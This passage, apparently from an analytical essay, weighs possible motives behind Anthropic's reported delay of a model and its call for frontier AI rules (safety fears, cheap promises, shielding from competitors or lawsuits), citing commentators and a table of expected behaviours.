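Support for pacing could also commit a company to very little. A company that offers to slow down only if everyone else does won't have to as long as one rival refuses. Tech Trenches applied this criticism to an earlier Anthropic pledge and thinks the November delay has a similar weakness, since Anthropic alone set the original date and will decide when it is satisfied. No outsider saw the first schedule. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

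The American Conservative suspects a cartel, arguing that rules only rich companies can afford would keep out newcomers and developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. A slower race would also let the incumbents cut their spending without fear of being overtaken. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, also thinks a slowdown would help the developers financially, since each new model costs more than the last. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let a regulator set the threshold. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the incumbents could shape the rules to suit themselves, because businesses lose influence over an issue as the public starts to care about it.

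Executives may also want protection from lawsuits. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five AI companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A company that has publicly asked for limits and follows an official standard might look less negligent after an accident. But Amodei's November proposals count against this reading, because he wrote that obeying the new rules should not excuse companies from paying damages and that states should stay free to set stricter ones. However, UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October, and that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise its language on overriding state laws.

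These motives can coexist in one company or one person, but they predict different behaviour.

| If the main motive is... | We would expect executives to... | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the technology | Accept lasting losses while rivals continue | Mythos withheld for months, a six-week delay, no long pause |
| A cheap promise | Keep the conditions vague and resist outside checks | Evaluators admitted, but no outside check on the November date |
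| Protection from competitors | Want costly rules for newcomers and open models | Rules proposed for the frontier only, threshold undecided |
| Protection from lawsuits | Ask for immunity in exchange for following rules | Amodei opposes immunity, the leaked bill is under revision |

One test will come in January, since Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and alignment have not improved enough. A longer delay would be expensive if Google and OpenAI kept releasing better models, so it would be hard to dismiss as a promise that cost Anthropic little. Starting on time would be much weaker evidence, since the work might really be finished. Anthropic could make either outcome more informative by letting its embedded evaluators publish the standard it had set and say whether Anthropic had met it.

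The antitrust suit could supply better evidence than any essay. If it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the plaintiffs could obtain the companies' private messages from the months before 12 September. Like the Northern Irish cabinet minutes, those messages might record what the executives expected a slowdown to cost them and what they feared would happen without one.
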